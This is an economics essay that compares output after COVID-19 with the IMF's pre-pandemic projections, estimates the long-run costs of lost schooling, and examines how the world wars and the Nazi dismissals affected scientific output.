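The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2019), published that October, contains the last five-year projections from before the pandemic. It gives growth rates for 2020 and 2024. The table below assumes that growth would have moved steadily from the first rate to the second, then stayed at the 2024 rate in 2025. It compares the resulting path of output with the path implied by the growth rates in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), starting both from output in 2019. Each figure is the percentage by which output was above or below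 the projected path. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little because the published growth rates are rounded.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −4.1 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +3.4 |
| Euro area | −7.3 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| United Kingdom | −11.2 | −5.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| China | −3.3 | −0.7 | −3.1 | −3.2 | −3.7 | −4.2 |
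| India | −12.0 | −9.8 | −9.4 | −9.4 | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Low-income developing countries | −6.2 | −7.3 | −7.7 | −8.7 | −9.9 | −10.5 |
| World | −5.9 | −2.9 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.3 |

The IMF revised its projections again in January 2020, but only slightly. It lowered its forecast for world growth in 2020 to 3.3 percent (World Economic Forum, *This is the IMF's latest take on the economy in 2020*, 2020) and expected China to grow 6.0 percent in 2020 and 5.8 percent in 2021 (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *IMF foresees steady global growth*, 2020). Using the January figures would shrink the 2024 world gap from 3.1 to about 3.0 percent, almost exactly the gap the IMF predicted in 2021.

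US output returned to its old path within about a year and then rose above it. Its lead may be slightly larger than the table shows because, according to BNP Paribas (2019), the IMF's October 2019 projections had the US slowdown ending by 2022, sooner than a steady decline to 2024 implies. Allowing for that puts output in 2025 almost 4 percent above the old path. Fernald and Li were therefore too pessimistic about the level, at least if actual output is a fair guide to potential.

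Euro area output was almost back on its pre-pandemic path in 2022, then fell further behind. Growth of 1.4 percent in 2025 about matched the old rate, but part of it came from Ireland, where reported output grew 12.3 percent and the accounts of multinational companies distort GDP. Britain followed a similar pattern with a larger gap. Its 3.3 percent loss of output equals about 2.3 years of growth at the rate the IMF had expected, and by 2025 the gap had almost stopped widening. Both losses look like level effects, though their cause is uncertain.

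China nearly closed its gap in 2021, but the gap widened again in 2022, when the country was still locking down whole cities. It has since grown by about a third of a point a year, which looks like a second drop in the level of output followed by slower growth. But China's growth was already falling before the pandemic, and the IMF now projects 3.3 percent for 2031. An ageing population and a long property slump explain that decline better than the virus does.

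India comes closest to a textbook level effect. Its output fell about a tenth below its pre-pandemic path in the year that began in April 2020, and it has grown at almost exactly the projected rate since 2022. The gap has stayed between 9.4 and 9.8 percent for five years. Because India grows so fast, the gap amounts to a delay of only 1.4 years.

In low-income countries the gap has widened every year, which suggests slower growth. But the average includes countries hit by other disasters. Sudan's civil war cut its output by 20.8 percent in 2023 and 23.4 percent in 2024, and Myanmar's economy shrank 12 percent in 2021, the year of its military coup. Chaining median growth rates, which are less sensitive to such cases, gives a gap of about 5 percent in 2020 and 6.4 percent in 2025. The typical low-income country therefore seems to have suffered mainly a level effect, most of it in the first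 year.

The old path for these countries was probably too high as well. The IMF had projected that their growth would rise to 5.5 percent by 2024, although it had averaged only about 4.5 percent from 2015 to 2019. Output in 2025 was about 6 percent below a path of steady 4.5 percent growth, compared with 10.5 percent below the IMF's path. India's path has the same weakness, because growth there had slumped to 3.9 percent in 2019 and the IMF was counting on a strong recovery. If India would otherwise have grown 6 percent a year, its loss is about 3 percent. The loss has still been severe for people in low-income countries, where output per head rose only about 6 percent from 2019 to 2025, compared with the 20 percent the IMF had projected.

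None of these records can establish a growth effect. With a standard deviation of 2 points in yearly growth, the average for 2023 to 2025 has a standard error of about 1.2 points, more than twice the shortfalls in Britain and China. In its April outlook, the IMF (2026) projected that world growth would settle at a little over 3 percent, down from an average of 3.7 percent from 2000 to 2019. But much of that decline comes from China, and the IMF does not attribute it to COVID-19.

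### What else happened after 2020

The gaps in the table include the effects of everything that forecasters in 2019 failed to foresee. The pandemic was the largest of those surprises in 2020, but by 2025 it was one of many, as a comparison of the four largest euro-area economies shows.

| | Output growth in 2020 (%) | Gap from old path in 2022 (%) | Gap from old path in 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
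| Spain | −10.9 | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| Italy | −8.9 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| France | −7.6 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Germany | −4.1 | −2.1 | −6.7 |

If the pandemic had caused the lasting losses, the countries it hit hardest should be the furthest behind. But Spain and Italy had much deeper recessions than Germany and have ended up in a better position. These are only four countries, and the Netherlands had a mild recession and is also on its old path, so deeper recessions don't generally lead to better outcomes. Still, the size of the fall in 2020 probably did not determine where each economy ended up.

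Most of Germany's gap opened after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Germany had bought about half its gas from Russia, and its output in 2025 was only 0.2 percent higher than in 2019. Output in Estonia, which borders Russia, was within 1 percent of its pre-pandemic path in 2021 but about 14 percent below it in 2025. Anyone who simply compared output before and after the pandemic would attribute all of these shortfalls to COVID-19.

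Government spending, by contrast, supported output. The United States spent about $5 trillion on pandemic relief, roughly a quarter of a year's output, and Italy gave homeowners a tax credit of up to 110 percent of the cost of renovations. Italian investment was 34 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019. Such spending speeds up a recovery, but part of it may only bring purchases forward. It also helped cause the inflation of 2021 to 2023, as did the war in Ukraine, which raised energy and food prices. Central banks then raised interest rates sharply.

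Immigration raised total output without necessarily raising incomes. US output grew 15.1 percent between 2019 and 2025, but output per head grew only 10.7 percent, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). That implies the population grew about 4 percent, compared with about 3 percent if it had kept growing at its 2019 rate, so faster population growth explains perhaps one point of the 3.4-point US lead. The effect was larger in Spain and Canada, where employment rose 12 and 10 percent over the same six years. Spain's total output returned to its pre-pandemic path, but its output per worker was about 2 percent lower than in 2019.

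The artificial intelligence (AI) boom has had its largest visible effect in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan's output grew 8.7 percent in 2025 and was about 17 percent above its old path. In the United States, output was already 1.7 percent above its old path in 2023, before most of the AI investment that helped widen the gap in 2024 and 2025.

Separating these causes will get harder. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) described a new war shock that was hurting energy importers, while demand for AI lifted countries in the technology supply chain. In October the IMF forecast growth of 1.1 percent for the euro area in 2026, according to Euronews' *IMF forecasts 3.1% global growth in 2026, with eurozone at 1.1%* (2026). That is below the 1.3 percent in its old projections, so the euro area's gap will widen slightly, and the pandemic is not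 a good explanation for that.

### Which kinds of damage lasted?

A pandemic can lower output for years by killing or disabling workers, driving people out of work, discouraging investment, or making firms less productive. Examining these separately helps attribute lasting losses to the pandemic, because any lasting effect must have come through at least one of them.

The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population. In Solow's model, losing 0.2 percent of workers lowers total output by only about 0.13 percent, and most of those who died were past working age. Long-term illness could matter more. In Britain, the number of working-age people neither working nor looking for work because of long-term sickness rose from about 2.1 million before the pandemic to about 2.8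 million in 2024, an increase equal to about 2 percent of everyone in work. It isn't clear how much of this increase is due to COVID-19, since poor mental health and long waits for treatment also contributed.

Most people who lost their jobs in the pandemic returned to work, although forecasters had worried that they never would, as happened in Europe in the 1980s. Combined employment in the seven largest rich economies fell 3.5 percent in 2020, passed its 2019 level in 2022, and was about 3.7 percent above it in 2025. Some older Americans retired early, but by 2023 a larger share of Americans aged 25 to 54 was working or looking for work than before the pandemic. Lost schooling could still reduce a generation's earnings, but most of the affected pupils have yet to start work.

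In rich countries, investment fell 3 percent in 2020 but was above its 2019 level a year later. By 2025 it was 12 percent above that level, a slightly larger rise than output's. The United States accounted for much of the increase, with a rise of 18 percent. Euro-area investment was up only 3 percent. German investment was down almost 8 percent, but it kept falling through 2025, long after the closures ended. Barrett and colleagues found that after earlier epidemics, the largest lasting loss in poorer countries was in capital per worker. The same may be happening after COVID-19, although aggregate growth rates can't confirm it.

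**Firms.** Mass bankruptcies would have destroyed know-how and working relationships that take years to rebuild. Governments prevented most of them with loans and grants, and insolvencies in many rich countries fell in 2020. Barrett and colleagues noted that US business formation reached a record in the third quarter of that year. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and more than 5 million in each year from 2021 to 2023. Many of these businesses never hire anyone, so the boom is better evidence that the pandemic did no lasting damage than that it led to faster growth.

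Remote work is one of the pandemic's clearest permanent changes. Americans did about 7 percent of their paid working days at home in 2019 and more than a quarter by 2023. The effect on productivity seems small. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors ran an experiment with about 1,600 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com. Those who worked from home two days a week got performance reviews no worse than those of colleagues who came in every day, and a third fewer of them quit. Remote work also saves commuting time, which GDP does not count.

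An early British study, cited by Barrett and colleagues, estimated that total factor productivity in the private sector was 5 percent lower at the end of 2020 than it would otherwise have been, and that 1 percentage point of that loss was likely to last. Output per worker is a cruder measure but covers more years. In the seven largest rich economies it grew about 0.9 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, against roughly 0.7 percent from 2008 to 2019. In Britain it grew about 0.3 percent a year, which was slow but no worse than in the decade before. British output per worker fell 9 percent in 2020 only because the government was paying the wages of people who had been sent home, and the fall reversed when they went back to work.

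This makes a lasting productivity loss in rich countries hard to find, but it doesn't rule out a small one. A permanent loss of 1 percent is well within the margin of error of these figures, and better luck or new technology could have hidden it. Cuts in research would also take many years to show up in productivity.

**Public debt.** Government debt worldwide rose from about 84 percent of GDP in 2019 to about 99 percent in 2020. This is the pandemic's most visible lasting effect on many economies, but it isn't itself a loss of output. Debt reduces output if it raises interest rates, leads governments to cut useful investment, or leaves them unable to respond to the next crisis. The central bank staff writing in VoxEU expected such cuts to be one way the pandemic would hold back investment. The risk is greatest in low-income countries, which borrowed less but pay much higher interest rates.

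### Did the pandemic scar less than a financial crisis?

Output is likely to recover faster after a pandemic than after a financial crisis. A financial crisis usually follows a long period of excessive borrowing, so households and firms spend years paying off debt while damaged banks hesitate to lend. A pandemic leaves machines, skills and banks in place. Once people feel safe, they can go back to the same restaurants and offices, and during COVID-19 many had saved money while stuck at home.

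The recovery in rich countries supports this. In 2021 the US economy grew 6.2 percent, the euro area 6.4 percent and Britain 8.5 percent, whereas the first year after a banking crisis is usually weak. By 2025 total output in the advanced economies was about half a percent above the path the IMF had projected in 2019, and output per head was almost exactly on it. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues estimated that financial crises in rich countries leave output per head almost 9 percent lower after seven years. The central bank's staff had attributed the lasting damage from such crises mainly to lost capital, and after COVID-19 investment recovered within a year.

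This also qualifies the finding by Aikman and colleagues that deep contractions do lasting damage whatever their cause. The 2020 recession was among the deepest peacetime recessions in most rich countries, yet it left much less damage than their estimates imply. It probably helped that the recession was short, as Barrett and colleagues' split between short and long recessions suggests.

Poorer countries had not fully recovered by 2025. Output in emerging and developing economies was about 5 percent below its pre-pandemic path, and the gap in low-income countries was as large as the loss from a typical financial crisis, or a little smaller if that path was too optimistic. These countries also avoided a general banking collapse, so avoiding one can't be the whole reason rich countries recovered.

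Government support most likely explains why the aftermath was mild in rich countries. They could borrow large sums at interest rates near zero and use the money to keep people in their jobs. In Britain output fell 10 percent in 2020, while employment fell only 1.1 percent. Barrett and colleagues found that countries with larger spending packages had smaller projected losses. Those losses were forecasts, and countries that can afford large packages differ from others in many ways, including how soon they got vaccines. Still, government support fits the outcome better than the idea that pandemics are harmless in the long run. It also means that the aftermath may be worse if the next pandemic arrives when rich countries can no longer borrow so cheaply.

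## Do lost school years lower growth or only one generation's earnings?

The pupils who missed school during the pandemic will be in the workforce until about 2080, so economists have had to project the cost of the closures, and their largest projections are several times their smallest. Some assume that skills raise an economy's growth rate, in which case a lost year of school lowers output permanently. Others assume that skills raise the level of output, in which case the loss ends when the last affected pupil retires.

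### How much did pupils lose, and how much have they regained?

Researchers compare results from different tests in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Per Engzell combined 42 studies from 15 countries. Pupils had fallen about 0.14 standard deviations behind, roughly a third of what they normally learn in a school year. The gap was wider in maths than in reading, opened in the first months of the pandemic and had not closed by spring 2022.

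Estimates of learning loss from school closures vary widely. *Quantifying the Macroeconomic Impact of COVID-19-Related School Closures* lists studies that found no loss in Denmark after 22 weeks of closure, a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations in Flanders after nine or ten weeks, and a loss of 0.56 standard deviations in Mexico after 48 weeks.

The best check on recovery is the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in maths, reading and science on a scale where one standard deviation is about 100 points. *International launch of PISA 2025* (Cormann, 2026) reports that average maths scores in OECD countries fell a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022, then another 9 points by 2025. Reading fell 14 points between 2022 and 2025, while science held steady. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that pupils of this age gain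 about 20 points in a year, though it warns against applying that figure mechanically. By that estimate, 15-year-olds in 2025 were about a year behind those of 2018 in maths.

School closures can't explain all of the decline in test scores. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, yet its reading scores fell about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and saw no significant change. Reading scores had also been falling since about 2012. A pandemic effect is more plausible in maths, where the average stayed close to its 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. The pandemic may also have contributed indirectly to the later decline, through more frequent absences. The OECD reports that the share of fourth graders who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7 percent in 2019 to 14.8 percent in 2023.

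American students have regained little of what they lost in maths. Fifteen-year-olds' scores fell 13 points in the 2022 round, and K-12 Dive reports no significant change since. By the 2024 national tests, fourth graders had regained about 2 of the 5 points lost after 2019, and eighth graders none of their 8.

It is still unclear whether the learning loss is limited to one group of pupils, who will eventually retire, or whether schools now teach every new group less than they used to. The two cases have very different long-run costs.

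### From test scores to a century of lost output

The largest estimates come from a method that the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann developed before the pandemic. Hanushek and Woessmann (2012), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth*, put the results of international maths and science tests from 1964 to 2003 on a common scale and averaged them for each of 50 countries. They then ran a regression of the form

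growth from 1960 to 2000 = a + b·(test score) + c·(income in 1960) + other factors

where growth means the average annual growth of GDP per head. When they used years of schooling instead of test scores, the equation explained a quarter of the differences in growth between countries. Adding test scores raised that to three quarters, and years of schooling no longer made a significant difference. Their main estimate of b is about 2, so a country whose pupils score one standard deviation higher grows about 2 percentage points a year faster. Other versions of the equation give between 1.2 and 2.0.

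Hanushek and Woessmann estimate the effect of lost learning by following the affected pupils into the workforce. Each year's school-leavers replace a small share of older workers, so the average skill of the workforce falls slowly, and growth falls in proportion to the shortfall. In *The Economic Impacts of Learning Losses* (2020), they estimated that losing a third of a school year would leave GDP about 1.5 percent lower on average for the rest of the century, a loss with a present value of about 69 percent of one year's GDP. *Quantifying the Macroeconomic Impact of COVID-19-Related School Closures* also cites losses of 4.7 percent in 2050 and 7.5 percent in 2100 from their simulations, figures that correspond to losing about a full school year.

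Hanushek and Bradley Strauss later estimated losses for US states from the fall in maths scores between 2019 and 2022. The largest state economies, such as California and Texas, each face projected losses of more than $500 billion, according to LA School Report.

### The same loss measured by earnings

In Mankiw, Romer and Weil's model, skills work much like machines, so better schools raise growth only while more skilled workers replace less skilled ones. A group of workers with weaker skills therefore lowers output only during its working years.

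Economists can estimate that loss from pay by assuming that people who earn less also produce less. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *COVID-19 School Closures* (2021) assumes that a lost school year lowers future earnings by 10 percent for pupils in grades 6 to 12 and by 13 percent for younger ones. An update of that work projected that US output would be 1.8 percent lower in 2051. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Future Output Loss from COVID-Induced School Closures* (2021) based its projection on how many pupils would end up with less education. It projected that annual US output would be 0.25 percent lower on average over 70 years. The loss would peak at 0.5 percent after about 25 years, when the affected children reach their prime working age.

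These estimates assume different amounts of lost learning and different effects of skills, so comparing them directly is misleading. A fair comparison applies both methods to the same loss.

### One example, two answers

Suppose 12 school cohorts each lose 0.1 standard deviations of skill. One cohort starts work every year and works for 45 years, so each makes up 1/45 of the workforce. After 12 years, the affected cohorts make up 12/45 of all workers, or about 27 percent.

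On the growth assumption, a workforce made up entirely of these people would grow 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points a year more slowly. When they are 27 percent of workers, growth is 0.05 points lower. Adding up the shortfall over the whole period gives

0.2 × (12 cohorts × 45 years × 1/45) = 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 percent

Growth returns to its old rate once the last of the workers who lost schooling retires, 57 years after the first one started work. Output stays about 2.4 percent below its old path, which is a delay of 1.2 years at 2 percent growth. The length of a working life does not affect the size of this loss because it cancels out of the calculation.

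*Returns to Skills around the World* (2015), by Hanushek, Guido Schwerdt, Simon Wiederhold and Woessmann, reports that workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned about 18 percent more. At that rate, a loss of 0.1 standard deviations lowers pay by 1.8 percent, and with 27 percent of workers affected, output is about 0.5 percent lower. Penn Wharton's figure of 10 percent per school year, with a school year counted as a third of a standard deviation, gives an output loss of about 0.8 percent.

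| Years after the first cohort starts work | Output loss if skills set growth (%) | Output loss if skills set earnings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 57 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0 |

The earnings assumption gives the larger loss for the first 15 years. The growth assumption gives the larger loss after that only because its losses accumulate and never end.

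The total loss is larger under the growth assumption than under the earnings assumption, by an amount that depends on the discount rate. If every worker had the lower skills for a single year, output that year would be 1.8 percent lower under the earnings assumption. Under the growth assumption, output would be 0.2 percent lower in that year and every later one. The present value of that loss is 0.2/(r − g) percent of a year's output, where r is the discount rate and g the growth rate. If r is 3 points above g, the total is 6.7 percent, nearly four times the loss under the earnings assumption. If r is only 1 point above g, it is 20 percent, or eleven times as much.

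### A one-off closure and a lasting decline

Even if the growth rate depends on how much workers learned at school, closing schools once has only a level effect, because later pupils learn as much as before and growth recovers as they replace the affected cohorts in the workforce. A lasting fall in growth would require schools to teach every later cohort less.

| Who learns less | If skills set growth | If skills set earnings |
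|---|---|---|
| 12 cohorts | Level effect: output 2.4% lower for good | Transitory effect: output 0.5% lower until they retire |
| Every cohort from now on | Growth effect: growth eventually 0.2 points lower | Level effect: output eventually 1.8% lower for good |

If the loss of 0.1 standard deviations continued in every later cohort, then under the growth assumption output would be about 14 percent below its old path after a century.

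The fall in PISA maths scores since 2018 is more than twice as large as in this example. *How Much Do Educational Outcomes Matter in OECD Countries* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2010) estimates that a permanent gain of about that size, 25 points, would eventually raise growth by 0.47 percentage points and leave GDP about 26 percent higher after 80 years. A permanent fall of 25 points would do similar damage. If the decline in scores lasts, it will therefore matter far more than the closures themselves, whichever assumption is right.

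### Which assumption has better evidence?

The link between test scores and growth is more robust than most cross-country results. Hanushek and Woessmann still found an effect of 1.3 points after dropping ten East Asian countries, and about 1.25 after controlling for property rights and openness to trade. Because growth might also fund better schools, they repeated the analysis with only tests taken before 1985 and growth after 1980. The effect was larger, though only 25 countries had the data.

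But 40 years of growth data can't show whether better skills speed up growth permanently or only while a country moves to a higher level of output. In the model with skills, that move has a half-life of 35 years, so nearly half of it would remain after 40 years. An economy with a pure level effect could therefore grow faster throughout the period. Hanushek and Woessmann acknowledge that their data generally cannot distinguish the two kinds of model.

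If higher test scores raised growth permanently, a country whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher would grow 2 percentage points a year faster and become seven times richer than an otherwise similar neighbour within a century. That is unlikely, because technology spreads between countries. Test scores also had a larger effect in countries that were poor in 1960, as we would expect if skills mainly help a country catch up by adopting foreign technology.

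In rich countries, a lasting effect on growth would have to come mainly through new ideas. Relatively few people do research, and many of them were top pupils. In OECD countries, maths scores at the 90th percentile fell 5 points between 2022 and 2025, while the average fell 9 points. If ideas also get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, even the gap left by discoveries this generation fails to make would slowly close.

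Hanushek and Woessmann also compared immigrants to the United States who went to school in their home countries with those who went to school in America, to estimate how much the quality of a country's schools affects earnings. The comparison is good evidence that schooling raises pay, but it doesn't show that skills raise a country's growth rate.

Past disruptions to schooling point to lasting but limited earnings losses. In *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Strikes* (2019), David Jaume and Alexander Willén studied Argentines who had lost an average of 88 days of primary school to strikes. As adults, the men earned about 3.2 percent less and the women 1.9 percent less. West Germany shortened two school years in 1966 and 1967 to move the start of the school year. Jörn-Steffen Pischke (2007) found that more of the affected pupils repeated a grade, but they earned no less as adults. Unlike in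 2020, however, teachers had time to plan for the shorter years.

Lost earnings could understate the cost of missed schooling, because a skilled worker may make colleagues more productive or invent something that benefits people elsewhere. They could also overstate it, because someone who misses school when others don't falls behind in the competition for good jobs, whereas a whole cohort that misses school together may lose less.

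On balance, the evidence suggests that the loss of output from school closures will peak at around 1 percent or less and largely disappear by about 2080. A small permanent loss is possible, but a growth slowdown of 0.05 percentage points lasting a few decades would be far too small to detect in any country's output figures.

The choice between these assumptions often matters less for decisions about schools than academic debates suggest. Hanushek and Woessmann found this when they projected the value of school reform over 80 years. Under either assumption, helping pupils catch up now prevents decades of lower output.

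## What did the world wars do to science and invention?

Scientists published less during both world wars, but their yearly output soon returned to roughly its prewar trend afterwards. The lasting damage fell on particular groups, such as scientists who lost access to foreign research and German universities that dismissed their Jewish staff. In the United States, government spending on war research led to decades of extra invention in the places that received it, but it is much less clear that the spending raised invention in the country as a whole.

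### Counting papers

Nobody can count ideas, so people who study the growth of science mostly count publications. Scientists have to publish to get credit, and the records go back to 1665. But a count gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one, and it rises when scientists split one finding into several papers. It also leaves out research that governments keep secret, which matters most in wartime. The physicists who built radar and the atomic bomb could publish little about them until the war ended.

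The number of scientific papers also grows several times faster than productivity, so it is not a direct measure of knowledge as growth theory uses the term. Most of the growth in papers probably comes from growth in the number of scientists. Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière followed more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998, and found that papers per scientist had not risen after adjusting for co-authorship.

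Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, pioneered the measurement of science's growth. According to *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), he counted papers in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society and references in the 1961 edition of a citation index. He concluded that science grows exponentially and doubles every 10 to 15 years, or 4.7 to 7.2 percent a year.

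Yearly scientific output dipped during both world wars, but the studies that Bornmann and Mutz review suggest that the effect was temporary, with no level effect. Anthony van Raan, who repeated Price's analysis in 2000, found that after each war science recovered to about the level implied by its pre-war trend. Price's curve ran above its extended pre-1914 trend for part of the 1920s and 1930s, but this "hill" almost disappeared in van Raan's data.

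These curves measure the growth of science only imprecisely, though. They count how often recent papers cite papers from each earlier year, and because scientists cite work less as it ages, the curves rise faster than science itself. In Bornmann and Mutz's data, citations to each year's work grew about 8 percent a year from the interwar period, while the number of papers grew only about 3 percent a year from 1980 to 2012. Errors of that size could hide a modest permanent loss.

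### Did the wars change the speed of science?

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, a later paper with the same main title, combined the publication databases Dimensions, Microsoft Academic, Scopus and Web of Science. They found that publications grew by an average of 4.10 percent a year, doubling every 17.3 years. They then used a computer to split the record into periods with different growth rates, at the dates that best fitted the data.

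| Period | Growth per year (%) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87 | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62 | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78 | 18.7 |
| Since 1952 | 5.08 | 14.0 |

Science seems to have slowed for a generation around the world wars and sped up again in peacetime. Bornmann and colleagues link the slower third period to the wars and to economic depressions, but they state that they did not test what caused any of the changes.

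The slow period in science does not line up well with the wars. It began in 1881, 33 years before the First World War, and ended in 1952, seven years after the Second. The wars also could not account for all of the slowdown. Even if science had otherwise grown 5.08 percent a year and nobody had published anything during the ten years of the two wars, growth over the whole period would have averaged 4.35 percent, well above the actual 3.78 percent.

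This method of fitting breaks will also find them in almost any series that drifts at random. Bornmann and colleagues treat each year's error as independent of the last. That can't be right for their data, which are a running total of all papers ever published, so a paper missing from the total in 1943 is still missing in 1944. Ignoring this makes the breaks look better established than they are.

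They chose the number of periods using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity, where lower is better. Four periods scored −549.85, and adding a fifth, which they associate with the Second World War, gave −549.89. Statisticians usually ignore differences smaller than about 2, so the scores give little reason to treat the war as a separate period for science as a whole.

The slump does appear in the physical and technical sciences, where adding an extra period improved the score by 63 points. This is consistent with secrecy, since governments recruited physicists and engineers most heavily. But the fitted slump runs from 1936 to 1943, so it starts three years before the war. In the life sciences, adding an extra period made the fit worse.

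A running total of papers can also make growth look faster after a war than it really is. Suppose a science's yearly output of papers grows 4 percent a year, halves during six years of war, and then returns immediately to its old path. The running total grows only 2.1 percent a year during the war and ends it 10.5 percent below its old path. Just after the war it grows 4.5 percent a year, because a normal year's papers are a larger share of a smaller total. The gap shrinks to 3.9 percent after 25 years, although nobody ever writes the missing papers. The same arithmetic makes the effect of a lost year of research fade in Jones's growth model.

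A rebound like this can explain a few years of slightly faster growth, but not seven decades of it. In Britain, growth in the running total fell to 2.62 percent a year between 1940 and 1948, then rose to 6.80 percent between 1948 and 1959 and 8.65 percent between 1959 and 1983. Something else must have sped up British science after the war. The most obvious candidate is government funding for many more scientists.

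### Cut off from the enemy's research

Comparing scientists whom a war affected differently helps separate its effects from everything else that happened at the time, which total counts can't do.

Before 1914, scientists read and cited one another across Europe and the Atlantic. The war split them into an Allied camp and a Central camp. Germany led the Central camp in science, and its scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending the German army's conduct in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists founded an international council that excluded the defeated countries, and the boycott lasted until 1926. Germany had sent 174 delegates to the mathematicians' world congress in 1908, but none attended in 1920 or 1924.

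Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the break in scientific communication partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the First World War, about 500 days by 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delivery time for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27.

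A study of papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930 found that after 1914, the share of scientists' citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent, relative to citations of work from their own country. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers as before, so most of them probably left out the new ones because they hadn't seen them, not out of spite.

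To find out whether this hurt research, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914. They compared fields that had relied on the enemy's best work with fields that had relied on work from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on Germany, the world leader in their subject, while American biologists had not. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year, relative to the biologists. Italian physicists, among the most exposed, published an estimated 55 percent fewer papers, relative to a field that had relied only on research from home.

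Exposed scientists also produced less work that led to a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Losing access to the top 1 percent of papers did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3 percent, and the harm was greatest for the most productive scientists.

The war disrupted science in other ways, but those don't seem to explain the result. It held up when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did much of the weapons work, and when they controlled for each country's war deaths. They also searched more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the exposed scientists had not died at unusual rates. The comparison with scientists who had relied on research from allied countries is weaker. Those scientists' output fell by about half as much, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.14 in the main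 estimate).

The exposed scientists had not caught up by 1930, but the boycott had ended only four years earlier, so the loss may not have been permanent. The study also follows only people who were already professors in 1914, so it doesn't show whether scientists who started their careers after the journals were arriving on time again did any worse.

It also doesn't measure how much science the world lost, because it compares groups of scientists and removes whatever happened to all of them in a given year. As a rough upper limit, a field that made a third fewer discoveries everywhere for the 12 years from 1914 to 1926 would have lost four years of progress. The real loss must have been smaller, because the scientists who led each field could still read their own work.

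### Bombed laboratories and dismissed scientists

On April 7, 1933, Germany's new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors, and more than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. About a decade later, Allied bombers destroyed many university buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing targeted departments because their research was already in decline, so the two events come close to an experiment on how losing scholars and losing buildings affect research.

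Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10 percent of its scientists to dismissal lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings to bombing lowered it by 0.05. Only the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run.

Growth theory predicts the same contrast between lost capital and lost people. Earlier work by Waldinger suggests that the damage from the dismissals lasted because the departments hired weaker scientists from then on, not because the remaining scientists became much less productive. Good scientists tend to go where other good scientists already are, so a department that loses its best people has trouble attracting new ones.

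The contrast might be smaller today. Much research in the 1940s needed only a modest laboratory, while a physicist who lost a particle accelerator now might wait a decade for another.

The dismissals were also Nazi policy rather than a result of the war, and they would have damaged German science even in peacetime. Departments competed for people, as the bombed cities of Japan did. A student who avoided a department hit by dismissals may have done good work in another, so comparing departments could overstate the loss to Germany as a whole. The loss to the world also depends on what the dismissed scientists did next.

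### The exiles' new fields

The National Refugee Service, an American aid organization, listed about 2,400 academics among the German Jewish refugees in the United States. Many struggled to find work. The chemical company Du Pont turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, estimated the refugees' effect on American chemistry. They left out physics, which had the most famous exiles, because physicists rarely patented their work and much of it was secret. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts between 1933 and 1941, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. The study covered the 166 US patent classes in which any of the 535 held a patent. Exiles had worked in 60 of these classes, and other German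 chemists in the rest.

After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent more in the patent classes of German-Jewish exiles, and the gain lasted into the 1950s, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

The exiles might have moved into fields that were about to boom anyway. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues predicted the exiles' fields from what all the dismissed chemists had worked on before 1933, when nobody could have known which subjects would flourish in America. The estimate rose to 71 percent. They think the first figure was too low because antisemitism had kept the exiles out of the most promising fields. But the estimates fell noticeably when they let each class continue its earlier trend, so some of these fields were probably already growing faster before the exiles arrived.

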